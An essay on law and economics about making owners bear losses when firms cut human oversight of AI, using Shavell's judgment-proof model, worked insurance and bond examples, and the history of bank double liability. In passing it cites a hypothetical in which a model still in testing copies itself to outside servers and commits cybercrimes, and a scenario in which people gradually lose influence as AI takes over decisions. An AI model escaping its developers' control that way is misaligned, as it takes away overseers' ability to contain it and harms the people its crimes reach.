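# Double liability, bonds and compulsory insurance as remedies for reckless automation

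## Why owners may not bear the cost of automation failures

Under limited liability, the rule that covers most large businesses, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested in it. This lets people own a small piece of a company without risking their houses, but when a company causes more harm than it can pay for, somebody other than the owners bears the rest. Lawmakers have at various times tried to shift some of that loss back to the owners by charging shareholders again after a failure, making firms deposit money in advance, or making them buy insurance. The same old problem now arises with companies that hand decisions to AI systems and dismiss the people who used to check those decisions.

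Suppose a company's software controls switching on regional electricity networks, and engineers review the operations it proposes (the figures here are invented). Dismissing the engineers would save $5 million a year but raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic blackout by one percentage point. Such a blackout would cost other people $2 billion, so the dismissals would do $20 million of expected harm a year. But the company is worth $200 million, and its owners can lose no more than that, so their own expected loss is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a year. On average, the owners would gain $3 million a year from the dismissals, while the people harmed by a blackout would bear the other $18 million of expected loss.

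In general form, let *s* be the yearly saving, *p* the added yearly probability of disaster, *H* the harm, and *E* the owners' exposure, meaning the largest sum they would in fact lose after a failure, whatever the harm to others. Removing the engineers pays the owners whenever *s* > *pE*. It leaves everyone taken together better off only when *s* > *pH*. With the figures above, the owners gain from the dismissals at any added risk below 2.5% a year, while the public gains only below 0.25%. Anywhere between those two numbers, the cut is profitable and harmful at once. (This treats owners as caring only about average gains and losses, which is roughly right for someone with small stakes in many companies and less so for a founder with everything in one.)

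Companies do make cuts of this kind. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of its review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year. By November, according to Guardian reporting recounted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), some employees were calling the result "a mess" and described teams with two-thirds or half of their former staff. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true. An average error rate reveals little about rare, very large failures, which drive the result in the electricity example. Meta illustrates only the removal of reviewers, since it is presumably rich enough to pay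 for almost any harm that a court would trace to a moderation error.

### How much of the loss the owners escape

Limited liability is only part of the reason losses go unpaid. A sole trader, who lacks that protection, can still cause more damage than he can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it owes, though some writers reserve the term for people with no assets at all. Someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 liability will treat it the same as a $30,000 one, and Shavell derives his model's predictions about care and insurance from that observation.

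Under limited liability, a company can be judgment-proof even when its shareholders could comfortably pay the full damages. A law that reaches shareholders' private wealth can help in that situation, but it can do very little when the harm exceeds the combined wealth of the company and its owners.

Even a large company may be unable to pay for the harm its automation causes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two disasters to illustrate how much harm a misused or uncontrolled AI system might do: Hurricane Katrina, at an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, at an estimated $16 trillion for the United States alone. No AI company could pay damages on the scale of the pandemic. Friedman argues that firms therefore have no financial reason to guard against harm beyond what they can pay, and the victims bear the remaining loss. A company with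 large assets would face this shortfall only in a catastrophe, but a small one might face it after a fairly ordinary accident.

Owners stand to lose even less if they expect a government rescue. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for the distortion that arises when firms count on a government bailout or subsidy. (Trout works at a company that insures AI risks.) Governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical sector collapse or to leave disaster victims without relief, and they often fail to charge for this implicit insurance.

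A rescue can make owners less cautious, depending on its terms. If the government rescues the electricity company and its shareholders keep half of their stake, they stand to lose $100 million instead of $200 million. Dismissing the engineers is then profitable for them if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the annual risk of failure. If the rescue saves the lenders but wipes out the shareholders, the owners lose as much as before. But lenders who expect to be rescued have less reason to check who is monitoring the software.

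### Would competition punish the careless firm?

Competition may leave a company little choice about whether to automate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms to come under intense pressure to delegate decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources as AI systems get better at making them. They think companies that keep strict human oversight would probably suffer a significant disadvantage, possibly large enough to make them uncompetitive. A firm that drops its human reviewers can charge less or decide faster, so customers and investors move towards it, and its rivals follow or shrink.

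Kulveit and colleagues describe several things that would speed up automation. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers face taxes and rules on human labour that have few equivalents for software. And once firms expect to automate a task, they stop training people to do it, which makes the automation harder to avoid. All of this can happen without anybody being reckless by temperament.

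Beyond accidents, they worry that humans could permanently lose influence. On their account, economies and states have served human interests fairly well largely because they needed human work and cooperation. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, and companies that grew rich by automating can spend some of the money on keeping the rules friendly. States also face pressure from each other to automate, since a country that relies on people for defence or administration may fall behind one that does not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A run of expensive disasters could presumably interrupt it.

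Liability could address only part of this worry in any case. A court can award damages for a blackout, but not when people gradually lose influence because thousands of companies each delegate successfully.

For accidents, though, there is a serious case that costly failures already hold firms back. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will do the most to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference in how these companies fared. The AI Futures Project's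 *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes that safety concerns will slow the adoption of advanced AI in the way they expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the check fails when companies can push the costs of poor safety onto others. Their essay gives this as the cause of past races to cut safety in American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. Those races stopped once regulation made the companies bear the costs. A judgment-proof firm can still push onto others the cost of any harm above its assets. The self-driving cases do not test that situation, because the companies could pay for their accidents, and much of the damage to Cruise came from a regulator's decision to revoke a licence.

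The optimists and the pessimists agree that having a person approve every AI decision is not a reliable safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this arrangement either to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They hope instead to rely on audits, monitoring that brings in a person when something looks wrong, and automatic cut-offs. A useful definition of human oversight therefore requires people to have the information, time and authority to stop or correct an automated system, so a reviewer with six seconds per case would not count.

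### Three ways to put the loss back

Double liability makes shareholders pay after the firm has failed. Many American bank shareholders were subject to it before the 1930s. When a bank failed, they lost their investment, and the receiver, the official winding up the bank, could then charge them up to the par value of their shares. Par value is the face value a company gives a share at issue, which may be far from the market price. This charge was called an assessment, and the proceeds went to the bank's creditors, chiefly depositors. If the electricity company's shares had a total par value of $50 million, the same rule would raise its owners' exposure from $200 million to $250 million, provided that the receiver could collect. The legislature's wording of the rule would determine whether people with unpaid damages claims shared in the money.

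A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a firm provides in advance and forfeits if it causes specified harm or fails to carry out specified duties. The firm bears a cost from the start, either in cash it cannot use or in fees to the guarantor. The forfeited money goes to a public authority, to repairs or to the injured, depending on the terms. A guarantor that pays will normally try to recover the sum from the firm. Unlike an assessment, a bond can penalise conduct before any harm occurs. For example, a regulator could make the electricity company forfeit part of its bond for leaving a control room unstaffed.

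Compulsory insurance laws require a firm to hold a set amount of liability cover before it may carry on an activity, as car owners must in many places. The firm pays premiums every year, and after an accident the insurer pays the injured people, up to the limit of the policy. The owners' exposure to a single disaster need not rise, but their premiums can reflect the risk they take. An insurer that covered the full $2 billion, and could see the true risk, would charge the electricity company about $20 million a year more without its engineers than with them, which would outweigh the $5 million saving. If the insurer could not see the difference, the owners would have less reason to take care than if they had no insurance, because someone else would pay for their carelessness. Economists call this moral hazard.

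Shavell (2005) notes that requirements to hold assets or insurance also improve victims' chances of collecting what a court awards them, a rationale unrelated to incentives. A measure could achieve this without changing any staffing decision.

### Deterrence, selection and the firm that decides

Deterrence works through the losses people expect, which affect their choices before any failure. Owners foresee the charge, so they keep the engineers. Selection works through costs, profits and failures, which make some kinds of firm grow and others shrink or disappear. It requires no foresight. A careless company can go out of business even if its managers never thought about the risk. Selection can also remove a careful company because it paid for engineers and its competitors did not.

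Selection is slow if it depends on disasters. At an added risk of 1% a year, the company that dismissed its engineers has about a 90% chance of avoiding the extra blackout for ten years and about an 82% chance of avoiding it for twenty, and it saves $5 million every year. A careful rival may well have closed before the blackout happens. The timing of each measure therefore matters. An insurance premium raises the careless firm's costs in the first year, whereas a double-liability assessment is charged only after the firm collapses and until then affects its conduct only through what owners and investors expect. Selection can also favour traits unrelated to care. A large flat bond, for example, favours firms with spare cash, whether or not they monitor their software.

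It also matters which firm faces the loss. A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses it in its own operations or services. Some companies, such as Meta, do both. The electricity company, as a deployer, decides whether to keep the engineers. The developer of its software decides how thoroughly to test the product and whether an operator can stop it partway through an operation. In one of Trout's examples, a firm uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. In another, which involves no deployer, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes.

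The competitive pressures also differ. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with firms that delegate their own decisions to AI, while Friedman describes a race among developers, in which any developer that moves computing power and capital from new capabilities to safety risks falling behind. Charging a developer for its customers' staffing cuts would do little to improve oversight unless the developer could influence how those customers staff their control rooms, for instance through its sales terms.

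Two questions remain about double liability, bonds and compulsory insurance. The first is whether they would make owners bear the losses that limited liability and rescues spare them. The second is whether bearing those losses would lead owners to favour human oversight. Owners who faced the whole $20 million a year would want fewer blackouts. They might keep the engineers, but they might also buy better software, install automatic cut-offs, or sell the business to someone with less to lose.

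## What economic theory predicts for each measure

Economists mostly study these measures with a simple model that Shavell set out in 1986, in which someone might cause an accident and might be unable to pay for it. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) used the model to compare requiring people to own a minimum of assets with requiring them to carry insurance. Neither paper models double liability or bonds, but the reasoning extends to both fairly easily.

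An injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, measured by what it costs him. Care lowers *p*(*x*), the chance of an accident, though each further dollar lowers it by less. An accident does harm of size *h*, and the injurer has assets of *y*. The law makes him pay for any harm he causes, careless or not (a rule called strict liability), but he cannot pay more than he has. So he picks the *x* that minimises

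*x* + *p*(*x*) min(*y*, *h*),

where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two amounts and represents his exposure. The cost to everyone together is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. If his assets cover the harm, these expressions are identical, and looking after his own money leads him to the right amount of care.

If an injurer's assets *y* are less than the harm *h*, he takes too little care. Care is socially optimal when the last dollar spent on it prevents one dollar of expected harm, but he stops when the last dollar reduces his own expected loss by one dollar. If his assets are a tenth of the harm, he stops when another dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

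He also does too much of the risky activity, because he gains from it whenever his benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, although the true cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million in assets.

A firm whose assets are worth less than the harm it could cause has little reason to insure voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer in this position buys no cover. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

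### Requiring assets, requiring insurance

An asset requirement bars people from an activity if their assets are below a set amount. Shavell assumes that the state can observe people's assets but not how careful they are or how much they gain from the activity. The rule then keeps out the poorest, who would have been the least careful and the most inclined to take part when they should not. It does not make those who remain more careful, because someone with $100,000 who meets the requirement still has $100,000 to lose.

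The asset requirement also shuts out some people whose activity would have done more good than harm. In Shavell's model, a requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The best requirement is always lower than the full harm, *h*, because a person whose assets fall one dollar short of *h* already behaves almost perfectly. Excluding him prevents hardly any bad decisions and blocks some good ones.

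These predictions assume that a firm's assets are fixed. Shavell acknowledges that firms can raise capital, and he cites a 1995 model by Rohan Pitchford in which an asset requirement leads owners to put more money into the firm, which then takes more care. A requirement can therefore increase care by bringing in new money, which a test that only decides which firms may enter cannot do.

Compulsory insurance influences behavior through the premium. Take a person with assets of $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which may persuade him to give up an activity that was not worth its risks. If the insurer can observe his care, it can also reward him with a lower premium. A precaution that cuts the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves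 him $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected liability if he were uninsured. Shavell proves that when insurers observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement.

Insurance makes people less careful when the insurer cannot observe how careful they are. Part of the reason is ordinary moral hazard, but Shavell identifies another effect that applies even to someone whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. A person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care. If the law requires him to insure against the whole harm, Shavell's 1986 paper shows that he takes no care at all.

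Insurance priced without regard to care can still work better than an asset requirement, because the premium discourages activities that are not worth their risks. In Shavell's example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100 however much care people take, so only people who gain more than 10 should take part. Two-thirds gain 5 and one-third gain 15. An asset requirement must be set at 50 to deter those who gain 5, and it then also excludes everyone who gains 15 but owns less than 50. An insurance requirement of 100 costs each participant 10, which deters those who gain 5 and excludes only those who gain 15 but own less than 10.

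He also constructs an opposite case, in which compulsory cover makes people with assets of 50 abandon a useful precaution. The margin is narrow, since the precaution costs 2.49 and saves them 2.50 when they are uninsured. The examples prove that either policy can be better, but they offer little guidance on which usually is. That depends on how much care matters and how much of it insurers can see.

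The best insurance requirement may also cover less than the full harm, because some people whose activity is worthwhile could not afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, which can borrow against future profits to pay it. He favours full cover for firms if insurers observe how much care a firm takes, but full cover may again be a mistake if insurers do not.

### One company under five arrangements

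As an illustration, suppose a company with assets of $100 million runs software that could do $1 billion of harm. Human oversight costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of that harm from 1.2% to 0.2%. Oversight prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, five times its cost. But it reduces the owners' expected yearly loss by only 1% of the amount they could lose, so it pays them only if they could lose at least $200 million.

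The example is greatly simplified. It assumes that the owners make the decision themselves and care only about average outcomes. The harm has only one possible size, and the company has no other creditors. A court always traces the harm to the company and collects everything within reach. The $100 million includes the value of future profits, which the owners lose if the company folds. Insurers charge premiums equal to the claims they expect to pay, with nothing added for overheads.

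The table adds each measure separately to the original $100 million. The last column combines the premium, the owners' expected loss and the cost of oversight if they choose it.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving to owners from oversight | Do they pay $2m for it? | Owners' total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of $100m alone | $1.0m | No | $1.2m |
| $60m of added shareholder liability | $1.6m | No | $1.9m |
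| $150m bond from new owner money | $2.5m | Yes | $2.5m |
| $500m of cover, priced on observed oversight | $5.9m | Yes | $3.2m |
| $500m of cover, priced blindly | $0.9m | No | $7.1m |

Shareholder liability raises the owners' exposure by $60 million to $160 million, which is still too little to make them pay for oversight. They would be indifferent at $200 million, provided that somebody could collect the additional $40 million. The extra $60 million has no effect here because oversight is all or nothing. If the owners could buy it by degrees, as in Shavell's model, the added exposure would lead them to take somewhat more care.

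Shavell's remarks on making third parties liable give another reason for caution about double liability. Extending liability from an injurer to a parent company or a lender puts more money at risk, which improves decisions about whether to undertake the activity. It directly improves care only if the newly liable party can see and influence what the injurer does. A founder who owns half the company can ask who is in the control room, but someone with forty shares in a pension account can only sell or hope that managers respond to the share price. Creditors may also watch the company less closely once they can collect from its shareholders.

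If the owners post a $150 million bond on top of their original $100 million, they have $250 million at stake, so oversight is worth its cost to them. This assumes they would forfeit the whole bond in the disaster.

Insurance with a premium that depends on oversight gives owners the strongest motive of the five measures. The premium for $500 million of cover is $6 million a year without oversight and $1 million with it. Oversight also makes the owners less likely to lose their company, which would happen in a disaster because the harm exceeds the cover by $500 million.

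If the insurer cannot tell whether anyone is watching the software, it has to assume that nobody is and charge $6 million. If it trusted the company and charged $1 million, the owners would skip oversight, and the insurer would pay out $6 million in an average year. After paying the $6 million premium, the owners have $94 million left to lose, so oversight is worth slightly less to them than when they were uninsured.

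Blind pricing barely affects care in this case because the company would have been careless anyway. It reduces care more at a richer company. A company with $250 million would pay for oversight if uninsured. With $500 million of blind cover, a disaster would still ruin it, so it would still pay. Once the cover passes $800 million, the uninsured part of the harm drops below $200 million and the owners dismiss the engineers. Shavell's 1986 paper gives a similar example, in which a utility worth $200 million must carry a $1 billion policy and might forgo extra inspections or better training if these did not affect its premium. Blind cover is therefore most dangerous when a firm has enough at stake to be careful without it and the cover is large enough to save the firm from ruin.

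*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, concludes that a fully insured provider with no liability of its own spends as little as it can on safety. The study favours coinsurance, under which the firm pays a share of each claim, and terms that tie cover to monitoring and disclosure. Coinsurance could work for accidents the company would survive, but it would do nothing to deter the billion-dollar disaster in the example. A 20% share of the $500 million claim is $100 million, which the owners would lose anyway.

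The last column of the table helps determine whether the company should operate at all. Suppose it earns $5 million a year before these costs. Including harm to others, running it costs $12 million a year without oversight and $4 million with it. If only the company's assets are at risk, it stays open without oversight, at a net loss to society of $7 million a year. Shareholder liability of $60 million does not change that. If the insurance premium depends on oversight, the company stays open and keeps the engineers, for a net gain to society of $1 million a year. If the premium ignores oversight, the company closes, which prevents the $7 million loss but gives up the possible $1 million gain.

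The bond is harder to assess because the table omits the cost of tying up money. If the $150 million earns two percentage points less in the bond than it would elsewhere, the company's costs rise by $3 million a year, and it closes. Because this cost is the same with or without oversight, it affects which companies can afford to stay open, but not whether those companies keep their engineers.

The $200 million threshold depends somewhat on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if its care fell short of the legal standard, so proper care removes its liability instead of making it less likely. Shavell shows that firms with limited assets are more careful under this rule. In the example, if courts treated missing oversight as negligence, the owners would weigh $2 million against 1.2% of their exposure, and oversight would be worth its cost once their exposure reached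 about $167 million. The $60 million of shareholder liability would still fall just short.

Care is also cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because victims cannot collect money the firm has already spent on precautions. T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this could in theory lead a poor firm to take too much care. Shavell notes that the effect shrinks as the chance of harm falls. Here it lowers the threshold from $200 million to $199.6 million, which is too small a change to matter.

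### Whose money is in the bond

The bond in the example changed the decision because the owners brought in $150 million that they had not previously put at risk. Suppose the company had instead posted $80 million of its existing $100 million as the bond. In a disaster the owners would lose the $80 million in the bond and the $20 million outside it, the same total they would have lost without a bond. Oversight would still save them $1 million a year, so they would not buy it.

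A bond of this kind does stop the owners from emptying the company before a disaster, because they cannot withdraw money lodged with a public authority. If they could pay themselves $80 million in dividends, their exposure would fall to $20 million and oversight would be worth only $200,000 a year to them. Boyd (2002), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, cites how often polluters abandon their obligations as a reason for such rules, and treats the rules as a complement to liability.

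Owners can also put assets out of reach by borrowing, because a lender with security over a company's assets gets paid from them before accident victims do. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models an entrepreneur who borrows to shield assets from victims. It finds that, for a given amount of borrowing, secured debt leads to more care than unsecured debt or outside shareholders would. A plausible reason is that a safe lender charges less interest, which leaves the entrepreneur with more to lose. But the entrepreneur borrows too much. Putting victims ahead of secured lenders prevents the excessive borrowing but weakens the incentive to take care, and making lenders liable weakens it further. Che and Spier prefer a rule that gives lenders limited priority. A bond funded from existing assets might have a similar effect, since it reserves a fixed sum for victims and leaves the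 rest available as security, though this is an extrapolation from their result.

Instead of depositing cash, many firms pay a guarantor, known as a surety, to back the bond. Unlike an insurer, the surety expects to recover any money it pays out. The American Bar Association's *Bond Provisions and General Indemnity Agreement* explains that an insurer sets its premiums expecting losses, whereas a surety assesses the firm much as a lender would and expects none. The bond protects the party to whom the firm owes the duty and does not indemnify the firm.

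The surety's right to recover what it pays makes the owners bear a forfeiture in full only if the company can afford it. If the company forfeits $30 million for leaving its control room unstaffed, the surety pays and then recovers the $30 million from the company, so the owners bear the whole penalty. In the $1 billion disaster, a surety that has paid out $150 million must compete with other claimants for the company's $100 million. Victims have more to collect, but the owners lose the same $100 million as they would without the bond. The surety has in effect become an insurer, and its fee will encourage oversight only if it can observe oversight.

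That changes if the surety can pursue the owners personally or insists that they post fresh collateral. According to *Surety Indemnity Agreement Video Guide*, a page from an American bond seller, everyone with a stake in the company must give a personal indemnity, as must their spouses, to prevent owners from moving assets into a spouse's name. Clark Hill's *Suretyship a Primer on Common Indemnity Agreement Provisions* describes clauses that treat the surety's records of payment as initial evidence of what the signatories owe, which leaves them to show that the payments were fraudulent. Such an agreement recreates shareholder liability by private contract, without capping it at the par value of the shares. It suits a family building firm, but it is hard to imagine a listed technology company collecting signatures from all its shareholders and their spouses.

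At the other extreme, a company may guarantee its own bond, a practice called self-bonding. *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017), by the US Government Accountability Office, describes its use by surface coal mining companies, whose "promise to pay" for restoring the land could replace outside money. Such a promise does not increase exposure and, unlike a cash deposit, does not stop the owners from taking assets out of the company.

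### Where the basic model can mislead

In Shavell's model, care reduces the chance of an accident but not the harm it causes. Human operators, though, may do more to contain failures than to prevent them. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework the model so that the chance of an accident is fixed and care reduces the harm. Some people then take the right amount of care and the rest take none.

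A company may take no care even when it could pay in full for a well-managed accident. Suppose a failure occurs with 1% probability each year whatever the company does, but $2 million a year of oversight limits the harm to $100 million instead of $1 billion. A company with $250 million would forgo oversight, because oversight would cost it $2 million plus an expected $1 million in damages, while going without would cost an expected $2.5 million. By Kim and Koh's formula, a company takes care only if its assets are at least the contained harm plus the cost of care divided by the chance of an accident, here $300 million. A regulator who set an asset requirement equal to the harm from a well-managed accident could therefore set it too low. Kim and Koh find that it is sometimes best to exclude everybody who would take no care, and that a requirement firms can also meet with insurance should be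 stricter than one for assets alone.

Exposure also shrinks when nobody can prove what went wrong. In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, examines this problem in professional services that use AI, where a provider might promise to compensate clients for faulty work. If the client checks the work with a model similar to the one that produced it, both models may miss the same errors. Bauer models the chance of proving a failure as a baseline multiplied by one minus the extent of this shared blindness. With a baseline of 85% and shared blindness of 40%, the chance is 51%. If victims of the $1 billion harm could prove the company's responsibility only 51% of the time, the $250 million at stake in the bond case would count as about $128 million, and oversight would no longer pay. A large blackout presumably leaves more evidence than a bad legal memo, so the discount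 should be smaller for a blackout.

Bauer's model also suggests that the cost of effective oversight could rise as the AI improves, rather than stay fixed. People keep the skill to rescue a failed task by handling failures, and they lose it through disuse. A better AI fails less often, so a larger share of the work must go through people just to maintain that skill. With illustrative rates of learning and forgetting, cutting the AI's failure rate from 10% to 1% raises the necessary share from about 9% to 50%. As oversight becomes more expensive, the exposure needed to justify it would rise too. This depends on Bauer's assumption that people learn only from real failures, which simulators and drills would relax.

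Finally, the case for compulsory assets or insurance depends on whether the victims are customers. Shavell argues that these requirements tend to do harm when a firm endangers only its own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. In some AI markets, that risk is hard for customers to judge. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes providers of AI legal help, often young companies with limited funds, whose terms of service restrict what users can claim. Someone who uses such a service because he cannot afford a lawyer will find it hard to judge the advice. In the blackout example, customers' judgement would help little anyway, because many of those harmed have no contract with the company that dismissed its engineers.

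### When insurers make firms safer

In practice, insurers can observe only some of the precautions their policyholders take. Trout's December 2025 article gives a framework for determining when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. He calls this outcome a net regulatory effect. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in the answer, though he states that it did not fund the research.

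Insurers can improve firms' decisions only if something was already distorting them. Limited assets are the standard case, and the expectation of a rescue has a similar effect. Trout adds that firms may neglect safety research that competitors can copy, and that overconfident managers may ignore rare disasters. He also draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm close to failing for ordinary commercial reasons takes even less care than limited assets alone would explain, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Evans and Gilpatric recommend asset requirements for this problem. Trout objects that a higher minimum would push more firms towards closure. His objection holds for a firm that cannot raise money, but not for one whose owners put more in.

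He thinks insurers can help less when the victims are customers, because some unsafe products already lose sales. They could help most with rare catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers.

Whether insurers realise that potential depends on what they do besides collecting premiums. They can inspect firms, make the insured bear part of the loss, refuse cover to firms without certain safeguards, pay for safety research and reject claims from those who broke the terms. Requiring safeguards is particularly relevant to oversight. An insurer that cannot price each company's software precisely might still make a staffed control room a condition of cover. It would have to check, but checking a rota is easier than estimating the failure rate of a novel system. (It is harder to check whether the people on the rota have the time and authority to intervene.)

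Trout concedes that AI insurers will struggle to price the technological risk of individual companies and may fall back on crude measures such as size and sector. He argues that such premiums can still discourage excessive activity, even if they do little to increase care. The blind policy in the table had a similar effect, closing the company without making it more careful.

Several conditions weaken an insurer's motive to scrutinize the firms it insures. When harm emerges decades later, the insured firm may no longer exist, so neither a deductible nor a higher future premium can influence it. Insurers pay for liability, not harm, so they may help a client hide evidence if that is cheaper than helping it avoid accidents. Trout prefers clear and strict liability for this reason. Competition can also discourage prevention, because an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client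 to a rival with a lower premium. A monopoly insurer would not have this problem, but under a negligence rule it could profit by keeping safety standards low across the industry, since courts tend to judge a firm against common practice.

Trout thinks specialised insurers control moral hazard best, especially mutuals, which their policyholders own. A mutual's policyholders pay for each other's accidents and often know the business well enough to spot carelessness. He therefore proposes a narrow insurance mandate for AI that would push the leading developers towards forming a mutual.

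Inspections are also more worthwhile on larger policies. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million receive a disproportionate share of attention. On the $500 million policy in the example, the owners' yearly cost is $7.1 million if the insurer cannot observe oversight and $3.2 million if it can, so they would pay up to $3.9 million a year for inspections. On a $5 million policy covering the same software, oversight would lower the premium by only $50,000, which is far too little to justify the engineers and perhaps too little to pay for the inspector.

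## How double liability for bank shareholders worked and why it ended

The worked example assumed that whoever collects from owners recovers everything that can be claimed from them. Receivers of failed American banks rarely did, and their records show how much they failed to collect.

In the early nineteenth century an American bank needed a charter from its state legislature, and the charter could set what shareholders owed if the bank failed. If it didn't, courts gave them limited liability. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn, 2015) describes how legislatures often changed the rules. Pennsylvania adopted double liability in 1808 and dropped it in 1810. Three New England states at first held shareholders liable only if mismanagement had caused the failure, but in 1833 Rhode Island made them liable without limit, whatever the cause. In 1829 New York replaced an early version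 of double liability with a state scheme that insured banknotes.

New York's constitutional convention of 1846 revived the rule, and it took effect in 1850. Several other states adopted it around the same time, usually together with "free banking" laws, which let anyone who met set conditions open a bank without a special charter. Free banks had to back their notes with bonds. The bonds protected noteholders but not depositors, and Bodenhorn argues that legislators added double liability to protect depositors too. States with more deposits relative to banknotes were more likely to adopt it, while heavier borrowing by a state's banks did not make adoption more likely.

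Senator John Sherman of Ohio brought the New York rule into the law for national banks, which the federal government began to charter during the Civil War. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) places the clause in the 1864 revision of that law, although the Sherman speech it quotes dates from February 1863. Sherman told the Senate that the extra liability would make creditors' protection "ample beyond all danger". His committee drafted a section on how to enforce the liability but left it out, trusting future Congresses to supply one.

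Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, count more than 50 Supreme Court rulings that upheld double liability, and hundreds more in lower courts. Meanwhile, the rule spread among the states, which still chartered their own banks, and 38 states imposed double liability or something stricter by 1929.

The federal statute made shareholders liable "equally and ratably, and not for one another", so a rich shareholder did not have to cover a poor one's share. It applied to the bank's "contracts, debts, and engagements". A law for AI companies would need different wording, because those terms fit strangers the firm has injured much less well than they fit depositors.

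### One share through a failure

The First National Bank of Chelsea closed on 16 August 1906, with 3,000 shares outstanding at a par value of $100 each. According to facts agreed by the parties to a later U.S. Supreme Court case, a receiver took over nine days later. On 25 September the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official in charge of national banks, ordered shareholders to pay $100 a share by 25 October.

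Suppose somebody had bought one of those shares for $150 (an invented price). When the bank failed, he lost the $150 and owed another $100, because the assessment depended on par value and not on what he had paid. If he delayed payment, the receiver could charge interest from the date of the assessment.

He also could not offset the $100 he owed the bank against the $100 it owed him. Courts made him pay the assessment in full and then claim his deposit on the same terms as other depositors. Across all national bank receiverships up to 1939, creditors recovered 63% of their claims. At that rate he would get back $63 of his deposit and lose $287 in all. An offset would have let him recover his whole deposit while other depositors lost more than a third of theirs.

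Some assessments were smaller than par, since shareholders owed only enough to cover the creditors' shortfall. A receivership could take years, so courts let the Comptroller levy several assessments as the losses became clearer, which meant depositors could receive some of their money early.

### Selling before the failure

A shareholder who expected the bank to fail could try to escape liability by selling the shares to someone who couldn't pay. Courts usually held the person named in the bank's register liable, even if that person had already sold, because depositors relied on the register to judge whether the owners could pay. They made an exception for sellers who had acted in good faith and done everything reasonable to get the transfer recorded.

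Charles Dewey's case shows how far the courts would go. Dewey was vice-president of the First National Bank of Orleans, Nebraska, and held 105 of its shares. In 1894 and early 1895, when the bank was already insolvent, he put them in the name of an agent with no money, who transferred 80 of them to buyers whose ability to pay was doubtful. The bank failed in May 1897, and the Comptroller assessed shareholders $86 a share.

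In *McDonald v. Dewey* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a shareholder who sold his shares knowing that the bank was insolvent and meaning to escape liability remained liable unless he could prove that the buyer was able to pay. Dewey therefore owed the full assessment on the 25 shares still in his agent's name. On the 80 that other people now owned, he owed only what was needed to pay those who had been creditors when he sold.

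With that limit, Dewey would have owed roughly $2,600 on the trial court's figures, compared with $9,030 if he had kept all his shares. The court found that people who were creditors when he sold still had claims of about $11,800 when the bank failed, and that only about $2,800 of this remained unpaid. An insider who saw trouble two years ahead could still avoid most of the liability by selling.

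Congress tightened the rule in 1913 with the Federal Reserve Act. Shareholders remained liable if they transferred their shares within sixty days before the bank failed, or if they knew when they transferred them that it was about to fail. English law was more lenient towards outright sales, even to a buyer with no money, although the Companies Act of 1862 kept sellers liable for a year.

A shareholder's death did not end the liability. In one case, a court distributed a dead shareholder's shares to his widow and children, who had to pay when the bank failed soon afterwards. A parent who put shares in the names of young children also remained liable, even if the bank was sound at the time and he was not trying to avoid liability.

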